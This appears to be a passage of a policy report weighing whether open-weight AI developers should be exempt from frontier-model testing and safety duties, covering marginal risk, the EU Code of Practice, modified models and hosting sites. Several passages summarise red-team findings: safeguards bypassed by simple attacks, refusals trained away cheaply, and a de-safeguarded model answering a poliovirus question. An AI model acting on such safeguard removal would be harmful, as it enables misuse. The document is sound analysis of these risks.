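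*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration, recommended that the government monitor open models and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet.

| Source | Restrict publication? | Test or audit open-weight developers? |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy | Yes, if the model fails its assessment | Yes, like closed developers |
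| Harris | Yes, until developers meet safety requirements | Yes, with a licence as well |
| Seger and colleagues | Yes, for some highly capable models | Yes, including tests of modified versions |
| Brooks | Only for an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce | Yes, if necessary |
| Gomes | Not without a supervised alternative | Yes, alongside safeguards built into chips |
| NTIA | Not in 2024 | Yes, with compulsory audits if appropriate |

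None of the six rejects testing. Brooks calls outside evaluation before release "relatively straightforward", and would also accept requiring developers to share the findings with a government institute and document their decision to release. Together, these requirements exceed what the White House reportedly asks of an open-weight developer.

### Whether the danger comes from the model or the release

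MacCarthy argues mainly that a model's abilities don't change when its developer publishes it. A model that can break into a hospital's network can do so whether it runs on the developer's servers or from a downloaded copy. Harris set out to find rules specific to open-weight models and found that nearly all of the candidates made sense for closed models too.

Brooks replies that identical rules can be much harder on open-weight developers, who don't control the copies of their models and share responsibility with everyone who modifies them. Harris agrees that closed developers can comply more easily. This is a good reason not to make open-weight developers monitor every user or shut down every copy, but it does little to justify excusing them from testing before release, when they, like closed developers, still have the only copies of their models.

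Publishing a model's weights can also make it more dangerous than a closed model with the same abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested Z.ai's model for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this result. But CAISI, which has no such interest, had already found gaps in the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2.

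The capability of these systems is therefore a reason to hold open-weight developers to duties at least as strong as those for closed-weight developers, as long as developers can carry out those duties before release.

### Releases that nobody can undo

Seger and colleagues emphasise that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Even if the developer posts a corrected version, people who want to exploit a flaw will keep the old one. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) is much more favourable to open models, but it also lists the inability to withdraw them as a distinctive property.

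One reply is that society has other defences, which work whichever model an attacker uses. Brooks points to companies that fix software flaws, banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control ingredients for weapons. Seger and colleagues accept that openness has helped defenders of ordinary software more than attackers, because many people can find and repair faults. They expect the balance to shift towards attackers with highly capable models, because faults in a model are harder to repair and attackers can retrain it for their own purposes.

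The permanence of open-weight releases also has benefits. AISI notes that downloaded weights give users a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers can't repeat an experiment after a company retires the model they used. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have been affected by a shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026, when the company switched off Fable 5 for 18 days.

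A mistake does more harm when a release is permanent, which is a good reason to check carefully beforehand. But permanence isn't evidence of how likely a mistake is, or of how much danger the model adds beyond the tools attackers already have.

### Calculating marginal risk

Marginal risk is the extra risk a release creates, given what people can already do with existing models and other tools. Suppose the chance of a major cyberattack in any year is 2.0 per cent (the numbers here are invented). A release that raises it to 2.1 per cent adds one attack every 1,000 years on average, while a release that raises it to 4 per cent adds one every 50 years.

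| Yearly chance of an attack | Increase | Chance of at least one attack in ten years | Extra expected damage a year, at $10 billion an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | None | 18.3% | None |
| 2.1% | 0.1 points | 19.1% | $10 million |
| 4.0% | 2.0 points | 33.5% | $200 million |

If the model were worth $50 million a year to its users, publishing it would be worthwhile at 2.1 per cent but not at 4 per cent. The model "could help with a cyberattack" in both cases, so knowing that is not enough to decide whether to publish it.

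The answer also depends on the baseline, the situation the analyst compares the release with. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack is 4 per cent after the new model comes out.

| What attackers already have in the baseline | Yearly chance without the new model | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software and web search | 2.0% | 2.0 points |
| The same, plus closed models with safeguards | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
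| The same, plus earlier open models | 3.8% | 0.2 points |

The same release looks ten times as dangerous against the top baseline as against the bottom one. The bottom baseline is the right one for deciding whether to release this model, because attackers would still have the earlier models if it were withheld.

Exempting all open-weight developers is a different decision, because it affects every future release. If ten models in a row each add 0.2 percentage points, the yearly risk doubles from 2 to 4 per cent, though each developer can correctly say that its own model changed little. Legislators considering an exemption should compare the risk from the whole series of releases with and without mandatory testing, because the small increase from one model doesn't measure the effect of a general exemption.

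The baseline should also include only what attackers can get. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at hacking, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected partners. AISI describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach that level, so it may have added a lot to what attackers could do, even though a closed model had the same ability months earlier. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December, probably added much less, because Kimi's weights had already been public for 27 days and Kimi scored higher on a general index. That index doesn't measure danger directly, though.

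The FRONTIER Act doesn't make clear whether its baseline includes earlier open models. It covers help with weapons that is "not publicly available", which might exclude help that people can already get from a published model. But its separate exclusion for information applies only if people can find that information somewhere other than a foundation model. A drafter should state explicitly whether the baseline includes these models.

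### What the studies of misuse found

Kapoor and colleagues proposed that any study of marginal risk should cover six points: who would misuse the model and how, how large the risk already is, which defences exist, what evidence shows an increase, how easily defenders could respond, and what the analysis assumes. They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. The group of 25 included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all support open models, but anyone can check a study against the list.

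They also analysed two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. People were already making such images with other software, including a bot that produced more than 100,000, but open models made the task easier for people without technical skill and let them train a model on a particular person. News reports had documented several cases with real victims.

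The clearest evidence of harm from open weights involves harmful AI-generated images, which frontier rules do not address. Many image generators can run on a phone or laptop, so they took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and the images fall outside the American definitions of catastrophic risk. Governments need other laws against these images, whatever they decide about frontier developers.

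The finding on software flaws is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code for a repair before users receive the update, and the model used this code to build attacks that would work in the meantime.

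Defenders can also use AI to find vulnerabilities. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave trusted partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, before comparable models were widely available, and that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Because the model was closed and its release was restricted, this shows the value of giving defenders a head start, but not that publishing the weights immediately would have helped them more.

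There is still little sign of an open-weight model causing a catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that they had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. The best-known incidents of 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face, involved closed models in their developers' own tests. Such incidents are more likely to come to light with closed models, because their developers keep logs and can disclose what they find. Nobody keeps such logs for copies that people run privately, so investigators may never learn that an attacker used one.

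### How far open models are behind

An exemption matters more when open models are close to closed ones in ability. Open models now reach the same level as closed models only a few months later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this lag on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla advocates open models, but its figure is close to the others.

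| Measured by | Date | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months; 6 for the best American model |

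All these figures compare open models with closed models that at least some customers can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models' true lag behind the frontier could be longer.

A model that is a few months behind overall can also be much less capable at a specific dangerous task. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when Moonshot published its weights in July. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 32 per cent on a test of building attacks on browser flaws, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. A regulator should look at how a model scores on the relevant danger, since its general ranking may be misleading.

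AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a period in which organisations with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities spread without safeguards. A rule requiring developers to wait 30 days between launching a model as a service and publishing its weights would lengthen a four-month lag by up to a quarter, but only if it applied to the developer with the leading open model.

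Many open-weight developers may not need an exemption, because their models fall below the thresholds in current laws. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, and that gpt-oss-120b and several DeepSeek and Z.ai models from 2025 each took between 4 and 5 × 10^24. All of these estimates are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a tenth of the American threshold.

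The newest models are larger, but they may still be below the American threshold. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of them active. By the usual formula, Ergo would reach the EU's threshold with about 30 trillion training tokens and the American one with about 300 trillion, not counting reinforcement learning. An exemption would matter more under a rule based on measured ability, such as the June order.

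### Publishing a model to avoid review

An exemption gives a developer an extra reason to publish a model's weights, and how strong that reason is depends on how the developer makes money. A developer that earns billions by selling access wouldn't give the model away to avoid a 30-day review. Brooks observed in 2025 that OpenAI and Meta were keeping their strongest models closed and publishing weaker ones. The incentive is stronger for a company that earns its money from something else, such as advertising or chips, and for one that was already close to publishing.

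There are no reports of a company publishing weights to escape review, though the White House exemption dates only from August. The exemption's more certain effect is that the government will not examine models before release if their developers would have published the weights anyway. That is enough reason to object to the exemption, even if no company changes its plans.

### Whether removable safeguards make testing pointless

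Some opponents of equal duties argue that requiring safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. They are right that removal is easy. Gomes cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove safeguards within minutes. MacCarthy describes a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus. The model answered, but the example doesn't show whether the answer was correct or went beyond what a web search would find.

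MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models. That is true of models that customers can retrain. But in Anthropic's comparison, the safeguards on the Claude models held up much better than those on GLM-5.3, so open-weight and closed models are not equally easy to misuse.

A better reply is that the argument rests on a confusion between safeguards and tests. The argument is a good reason not to rely on refusal training, and also a reason to require worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

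### Power, competition and research

Supporters of open models value them partly because they spread control. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a closed developer alone decides what its model will and won't do, while anyone can adapt an open one to different values or languages. Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few companies. Gomes makes a similar point about poorer countries, citing a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs.

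Many people use open models. Brooks reports that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. These counts include abandoned experiments and near-copies, so they show interest more than economic value. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. Mozilla reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much.

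Open models also help with safety research. Scientists who study a model's internal workings need its weights, and AISI has a team that relies on them. Seger and colleagues suggest giving approved researchers special access to closed models instead. That would keep some of the benefit, but the developer would choose the researchers and could withdraw access from one who published embarrassing results. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee transparency, though. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none disclosed enough about its training data to meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

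These are strong arguments against a ban, since an unreleased model can't spread power or lower prices. But they support an exemption from testing only if the tests would stop developers from publishing their models. Many of the benefits also come from models far below any frontier threshold. Mozilla's examples include speech models for the Māori language and a program that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone. Brooks would object that this leaves users with open models for small tasks but dependent on a few companies for the most capable ones. Safety tests can't settle how much that dependence matters, which is a political judgement.

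### What compliance would cost

One argument for an exemption is that small developers can't afford duties designed for large companies. Little evidence has been published on what the current laws cost an open-weight developer, but the figures used earlier give a rough estimate. A limited audit (up to $600,000), the computing for one worst-case test (about $1 million) and the hypothetical registration fee ($200,000) would total up to about $1.8 million a year for a developer with one major release.

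| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual revenue | $10 million | $67 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 18% | 2.7% |
| Annual spending on AI | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cost as a share of AI spending | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Salaries and legal advice could easily double these figures, and a second major release would add another test. Even so, the cost would be small compared with the roughly $160 million of computing needed to train the model. It would be a large share of Laboratory A's revenue, but any investor who can fund $500 million a year of AI spending can also fund the tests. Cost is therefore a weak reason to exempt open-weight developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations.

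Compliance costs are a much better argument against low thresholds than for exempting open weights. Harris proposed several criteria, any one of which could classify a model as higher risk, including a training cost above $100,000 or more than 10 billion parameters. A university that spent $100,000 on training would then face compliance costs of up to eighteen times that amount. It would have good reason to object, but a higher threshold would help it more directly than an open-weight exemption, and would also help small closed developers.

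Brooks is more worried about legal uncertainty. If a developer may have to pay for harm caused by strangers who modified its model, it can't put an upper limit on the cost, and a cautious developer may decide not to publish. This was a serious problem with the early drafts of SB 1047 but is less serious under the current state laws.

### Foreign models

If American developers stop releasing open-weight models, people can download Chinese ones instead. According to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers release highly capable open-weight models. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one.

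Stopping the release of an American open model does more good when that model is well ahead of every other open model in a dangerous ability. Suppose a regulator stops Laboratory B from publishing a model that would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 2 to 4 per cent, and a foreign company publishes an equally dangerous model three months later. The refusal prevents only three months of extra risk, or about half a percentage point in total. If the foreign model is already public, the refusal prevents almost nothing.

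Gomes adds that restrictions could make matters worse by driving people to unsupervised providers. As indirect evidence, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions on AI, but they don't measure what happens when a government restricts the publication of a particular model.

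MacCarthy would require all developers, wherever they are based, to comply before selling a model in the United States, and would seek China's cooperation on the most serious risks. He thinks exempting open models gives away an incentive for China to cooperate. Whether China would accept this bargain is a matter of political judgement.

Foreign competition is a weaker objection to testing, because a test need not delay a release by much. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with selected security partners. An American rule requiring 30 days of testing would put a domestic developer about two weeks behind a competitor that tested for as long as Z.ai did. That delay might annoy the developer, but it wouldn't be long enough to give Chinese companies the market.

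### Who should have to prove what

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and NTIA received 332 public comments before reporting. NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It called it "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits, as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

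NTIA (2024) advised against restricting the weights of "currently available systems", but NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* kept open the option of restricting some classes of weights later. It also recommended that the government measure the lag between open and closed models and, if appropriate, require audits and disclosures for both. People sometimes cite the report as official support for leaving open models alone, which goes further than its advice.

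Open models have improved greatly since 2024. On Epoch AI's general index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in spring 2026, compared with 129 for the November 2024 version of OpenAI's closed GPT-4o. The difference is almost three times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Governments have also begun to collect the evidence NTIA wanted, including measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones. NTIA's 2024 advice to monitor is still sensible, but its conclusion about restrictions applied to much weaker models.

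NTIA also noted a risk in waiting for evidence, since proof that a model is dangerous may come only after its release. Brooks would accept that risk and require strong evidence before any restriction. Özcan and colleagues would require the developer to show that a model is safe enough before making access more open. More data will help, but it can't settle how much danger a society should accept while the evidence is incomplete.

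Suppose analysts can only narrow their estimate of how much a new model adds to the yearly chance of an attack to between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. Using the earlier figures, the expected damage is between $10 million and $200 million a year, while the benefits are $50 million. Someone who shares Brooks's view would let the developer publish the weights, and someone who shares the view of Seger and colleagues would make it wait. Both should want a $1 million test that could narrow the range, and the reasons for requiring one are the same whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights.

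## Fitting each duty to developers who cannot recall a model

An open-weight developer has as much control over its model as a closed developer does until it publishes the weights, so the duties that come before publication can apply unchanged. Later duties are harder to apply because many depend on the model running on the developer's servers. A drafter could drop those duties for open-weight developers, but the law would then require almost nothing of them after release. The alternative is to replace each duty with one the developer can carry out.

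| Duty | Change needed for published weights | Workable form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Same filing | None specific to open weights |
| Safety framework | None | Same document, including the rules for deciding to publish | Developer may set weak thresholds, as a closed one may |
| Evaluation before release | None to the duty itself | Tests include versions other people could make | Misses methods that people invent later |
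| Protection of weights before release | None | Same security until publication | A theft ends any plan for a careful release |
| Monitoring of use | New form | Searches of public sources, and a channel for reports | Misses private misuse |
| Incident reporting | New form | Reports of what the developer learns | Developer may learn late or never |
| Suspension of users | New form | Licence terms, and suspension on the developer's own service | Criminals ignore licences |
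| Correction | New form | Corrected version, warnings and documentation for modifiers | Old copies stay in use |
| Shutdown | New form | Staged release, a stricter decision before publication, and removal of the official download | Nothing reaches existing copies |

The European Union has already adapted some of these duties. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives developers of systemic-risk models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the Code must protect a model's weights only until they publish or securely delete them. The FRONTIER Act similarly limits its security duty to "nonpublic" weights.

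The Code also waives the security duty for any model less capable than one people can already download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, which may extend the waiver to more models. A model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, so a statute should apply the waiver only if the model is weaker for every covered harm.

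### Monitoring and incident reports

An open-weight developer has logs only from services it runs itself, so it needs other ways to detect misuse. Samwald and colleagues suggest monitoring methods such as anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find faults, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. For example, a developer could search public sites for altered versions of its model and test the most popular ones. These methods find misuse that leaves public traces, but someone using a private computer to plan a biological attack might leave none.

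Incident reports need a deadline that the developer can meet. Under the Code, the time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must eventually explain which inputs led to the incident. An open-weight developer will rarely have the attacker's inputs, but the Code only requires an explanation to the best of its knowledge and lets it record what it doesn't know.

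If a reporting deadline starts only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, developers have a reason not to look for incidents. The Code reduces this problem by requiring them to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and modifiers how to report incidents. A statute could also require developers to read incoming reports within a set time, such as three working days.

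Victims and researchers may discover misuse before the developer does. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially to the Under Secretary of Commerce. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer but makes reviewing public reports optional. With open-weight models, public reports may be the only early evidence of misuse, so officials should at least have to screen them all. They would need staff for this, because some reports would be mistaken or malicious.

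The bill's definition of an incident is also a poor fit for published weights, because it includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights. If a licence forbids removing safeguards, each copy that appears online without them might count as an incident, and the developer might have to report it within 72 hours of learning about it. Congress could avoid this by limiting that part of the definition to nonpublic weights.

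### Suspending users

An open-weight developer's nearest equivalent to closing an abuser's account is a licence that forbids dangerous uses and ends when someone breaks its terms. Because the developer can sue, a company with assets and a reputation has good reason to comply, but a criminal has much less. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

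A legal duty to suspend users should therefore cover only services the developer runs. The law could also require the developer to act on licence breaches it learns about, starting by demanding that the user stop. That would help against careless companies but not anonymous attackers.

### Correction and shutdown

To correct a fault, an open-weight developer can post a new version, label the old one unsafe and warn the users it can contact. Only cooperative users are likely to switch.

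Good documentation helps the many people who modify a model for innocent reasons. It should state how much computing power the original training used, which safeguards failed when testers retrained the model, and which filters a business should add before offering the model to customers. The developer could also supply safety tests to run after retraining, since retraining can accidentally weaken safeguards. A detailed account of how the safeguards fail would also help attackers, so the developer should describe the weakness without publishing the method.

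Shutdown has no full substitute. Asked in September 2026 about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An open-weight developer that received such an order could only remove its own download page and stop its hosted service. A statute should define shutdown as ending the access that the developer controls, as the final version of California's SB 1047 did. Orders to hosting sites need separate rules.

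Because open-weight developers can't withdraw a model after release, the law should set them a stricter test for publishing one. Under the Code, a developer may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and must also act if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable. A statute could require an open-weight developer to show that the risks should stay acceptable for a longer period, such as two years, even as computing gets cheaper and tools improve. However, nobody can forecast AI reliably over two years, and a cautious regulator could use that uncertainty to block almost any release.

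The Code also requires a developer to state which foreseeable changes would undermine its safety case, such as a cheaper way to retrain the model. A closed-model developer could respond to such a change by withdrawing the model, while an open-weight developer could use the list to decide when to warn hospitals, software companies and others who may need to defend themselves.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later, unless it finds a reason not to. Samwald and colleagues list this as an example of a safety measure. During the hosted stage, the developer has all the controls that the developer of a closed model has. It can also learn from real users, who may find ways to get more out of the model than its testers did.

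Outside evaluators can use this time too. Under the Code, developers generally have to give some of them access to the version with the fewest safeguards, which is closer to what an attacker would have once the weights are public. A developer normally can't stop an evaluator from publishing findings for more than 30 business days. Sixty days is about 42 business days, so an evaluator who reports a flaw in the first two weeks could publish it before the weights come out.

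The hosted stage has a serious weakness, because attackers who know that the weights are coming can wait for them. A small service may also attract no serious attackers at all. If one user in 100,000 would try to plan a major attack, a service with 50,000 users would have only a 39 per cent chance of including at least one. Sixty days without incident are therefore weak evidence of safety and can't replace a worst-case test on a modified version.

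The law must also require a new decision at the second stage, as the FRONTIER Act may do. EU law is less explicit. According to the European Commission (2025), a developer places a model on the market when it first makes it available there, whether through a hosted service or a download, so publishing the weights later doesn't count as a second placing.

The Code largely closes this gap. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the developer's earlier reasons for finding it safe, the developer must complete a new assessment before making the change available. Publishing weights should meet that test, but the Code doesn't explicitly say so. A statute should name publication as a separate trigger for a new assessment.

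### Who answers for a modified model

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission generally treats anyone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For example, training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 operations. Anyone modifying that model would generally become a provider by using more than 2 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $22 million at the chip prices used earlier.

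Because the original model poses systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. The modifier must therefore meet the systemic-risk duties, although its technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary only need to cover the modification. The Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a lower threshold applies. For an original with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. A company that used 5 × 10^24 operations to modify the model in this example would be well below the ordinary threshold but above the lower one. If the original developer published the model's training compute, modifiers could use the ordinary threshold.

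The next table compares three ways to modify the same model. The first uses three million tokens of examples to train away its refusals, the second is $1 million of specialist biology training, and the third is further training on ten trillion tokens of text in European languages.

| Modification | Operations | Share of original compute | Cost of computing | New provider? | Likely effect on danger |
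|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove refusals | 7.2 × 10^18 | 0.000012% | About $8 | No | Possibly large |
| Add specialist biology training | 9 × 10^23 | 1.5% | $1 million | No | Possibly large |
| Add European languages | 2.4 × 10^25 | 40% | About $27 million | Yes | Probably small |

Removing the refusals would cost more than $8 in practice, because the modifier would need to rent enough chips to hold such a large model. The removal would still use almost three million times less computing than the threshold. The language project would probably add little danger but would trigger the full systemic-risk duties.

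The one-third rule is only an indicator of the guidelines' underlying test, which is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission could therefore argue that removing the refusals meets that test. The modifier could cite the Commission's *General FAQ*, under which modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above the one-third threshold. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

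The guidelines also leave open whether several small modifications are counted together. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises modifiers to keep a running total in case they are. Three rounds of 8 × 10^24 operations would each be below the threshold in this example, but together they would exceed it. The Commission should count successive changes by the same company together, because otherwise a modifier could avoid the duties by splitting its training into rounds.

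Other rules can apply to anyone who modifies a model, however much computing power they use. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, explains that someone whose changes produce a "high-risk" AI system may become its provider. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use, such as screening job applicants. Gomes adds that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make businesses liable for modified models they deploy, but notes that liability does little about non-commercial misuse.

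The original developer should be responsible for cheap modifications that it could have foreseen, because it can test for them before publication. The Code already requires safeguards robust enough for the planned form of release, including against retraining, and its risk assessments cover versions with few or no safeguards. But the developer's duty should be to test and decide carefully, without the unlimited liability that Brooks warned about.

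A large modifier should answer for its own changes. A company that runs a modified model as a service should also have to monitor the model, suspend abusers and shut it down if necessary, because the company has control that the original developer lacks. The European Commission has moved in this direction. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that, under newer guidance, duties may shift with the extent of the modification and with operational control over the resulting system. These duties would do little against an anonymous person who posts an altered copy and disappears.

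### One release from start to finish

Laboratory C is an invented company that has signed the Code and plans to publish the 6 × 10^25-operation model in Europe. The model is below the American compute thresholds, so only the European rules apply.

On 1 March 2027 the laboratory settles its training plan and sees that the model will exceed 10^25 operations. By 15 March it must notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate and method. Under the Code, it then has four weeks, until 12 April, to confirm its safety framework. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can also require the laboratory to protect the weights from theft. The laboratory can't yet report what the model will be able to do, and it doesn't need the Commission's permission to train.

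The laboratory trains the model on 20,000 chips for 70 days, finishing in June. It tests the model, then spends $1 million retraining a copy to be as dangerous as possible. Both versions stay below the laboratory's thresholds. A rule can fairly require the laboratory to do this work, report failed tests and admit outside evaluators, but no rule can make it test a retraining method that nobody has invented. The laboratory generally has to give the AI Office a full report by the time it launches the model.

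Hosted access begins on 1 July. European law doesn't require a hosted stage, but the laboratory has committed to 60 days, and a statute could make that compulsory. During this period, the law can require the laboratory to do everything a closed developer must do. In the third week, an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past the filter. The laboratory fixes the filter for all users that afternoon, but the fix won't carry over to the published weights.

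The laboratory also finds in the logs that one customer has connected the model to better hacking tools than the testers used. This matters more, because anyone could do the same once the weights are published. The laboratory repeats its worst-case test with those tools, and the score rises but stays below the threshold. If the score had exceeded it, the laboratory would have had to keep the weights private, though it might have continued the hosted service with stronger safeguards.

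The laboratory updates its report and publishes the weights on 30 August, with documentation for people who modify the model. Its duty to keep these weights secure ends that day. It must still monitor its own service, search public sources and run a channel for reports. It can't be required to know who has downloaded copies from other sites or what they do with them.

On 20 October a security researcher tells the laboratory that someone used a copy of its model, altered to remove its refusals, to break into a hospital and steal records. The laboratory has until 25 October to report a serious cybersecurity breach, or until 22 October if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It must report what it knows about the harm and the model's role, then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident.

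The AI Office can also ask for the laboratory's test records. It sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE reports that the office usually starts with technical discussions and expects to use its formal powers if those fail. The laboratory cannot provide the attacker's prompts in either case, because it never had them.

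The laboratory can be required to retest the model, warn users and hospitals, and post a safer version. The Commission could also order it to remove the original download. That would stop some new users from getting the old version, but the laboratory couldn't cut off the attacker's access, repair the altered copy or retrieve other copies. The attacker changed the model far too little to count as a provider under the one-third rule, so the police would have to pursue them under ordinary criminal law.

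Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the developer has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the model's risks. The developer can therefore resolve the incident without recalling the model, and must submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It must also take the attack into account when it assesses its next model, whose weights it can still decide not to publish.

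## Reaching hosting sites, cloud providers and developers abroad

European officials could demand records from the fictional Laboratory C because it cooperated with them. They would have much less power over a company that trains its models in China, keeps no staff or money in Europe, and posts the weights online. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish many of the strongest open-weight models. An American or European law can formally cover these companies, but a fine has little effect if the regulator cannot collect it.

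A regulator can still act against companies in its own country that store these models, run them or build products on them. It can also set conditions for selling in its market.

| Who the regulator can reach | Possible duty | Who pays | How people could avoid it | What lawful users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site that stores weights | Remove a prohibited model and close copies of it | The site | Foreign sites, direct file sharing | The model, and work that depends on it |
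| Cloud company that runs the model as a service | Filter requests, watch for misuse, suspend abusers | The provider, then its customers | Foreign providers | Some privacy |
| Cloud company that rents out chips | Check customers' identity, act on reports of abuse | The provider, then its customers | Foreign providers, their own hardware | Anonymity and some time |
| Business that builds on the model | Use only models that passed a test | The business | Hiding where the model came from | Cheaper products |
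| Foreign developer that sells in the country | Test before selling | The developer | Giving the weights away and selling nothing there | Access, if the developer leaves |

### Sites that store weights

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could order it to take down a dangerous model. Requiring the company to vet every model in advance would be impractical. Gomes cites a count of more than two million public models on the site by 2025. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about 185 years of full-time work. A rule could instead cover only very large models, which a site can identify automatically by file size. The site could accept one only if the developer had filed test results. A Chinese developer that wanted American users would then have a practical reason to test.

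A takedown order also has to deal with copies. A site can block exact copies using a hash, a short code calculated from the file, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Comparing a sample of the weights works better, because light retraining changes each weight only slightly. Someone hiding a copy could still defeat a simple comparison by reordering the units inside the network, which doesn't change the model's answers. They could also post the copy on a foreign site, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, or on a file-sharing network that no company controls.

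In 2025 the Trump administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. No company can honestly give that guarantee, so a cautious one would probably drop every Chinese model, including small ones that only translate documents.

American copyright law has a milder rule, under which a website generally avoids liability for what its users upload if it removes infringing material promptly after receiving a notice. A similar rule for model weights would make the regulator responsible for finding dangerous models. The rule should let uploaders appeal, because a mistaken removal could break products and experiments that rely on the model.

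### Companies that run the models

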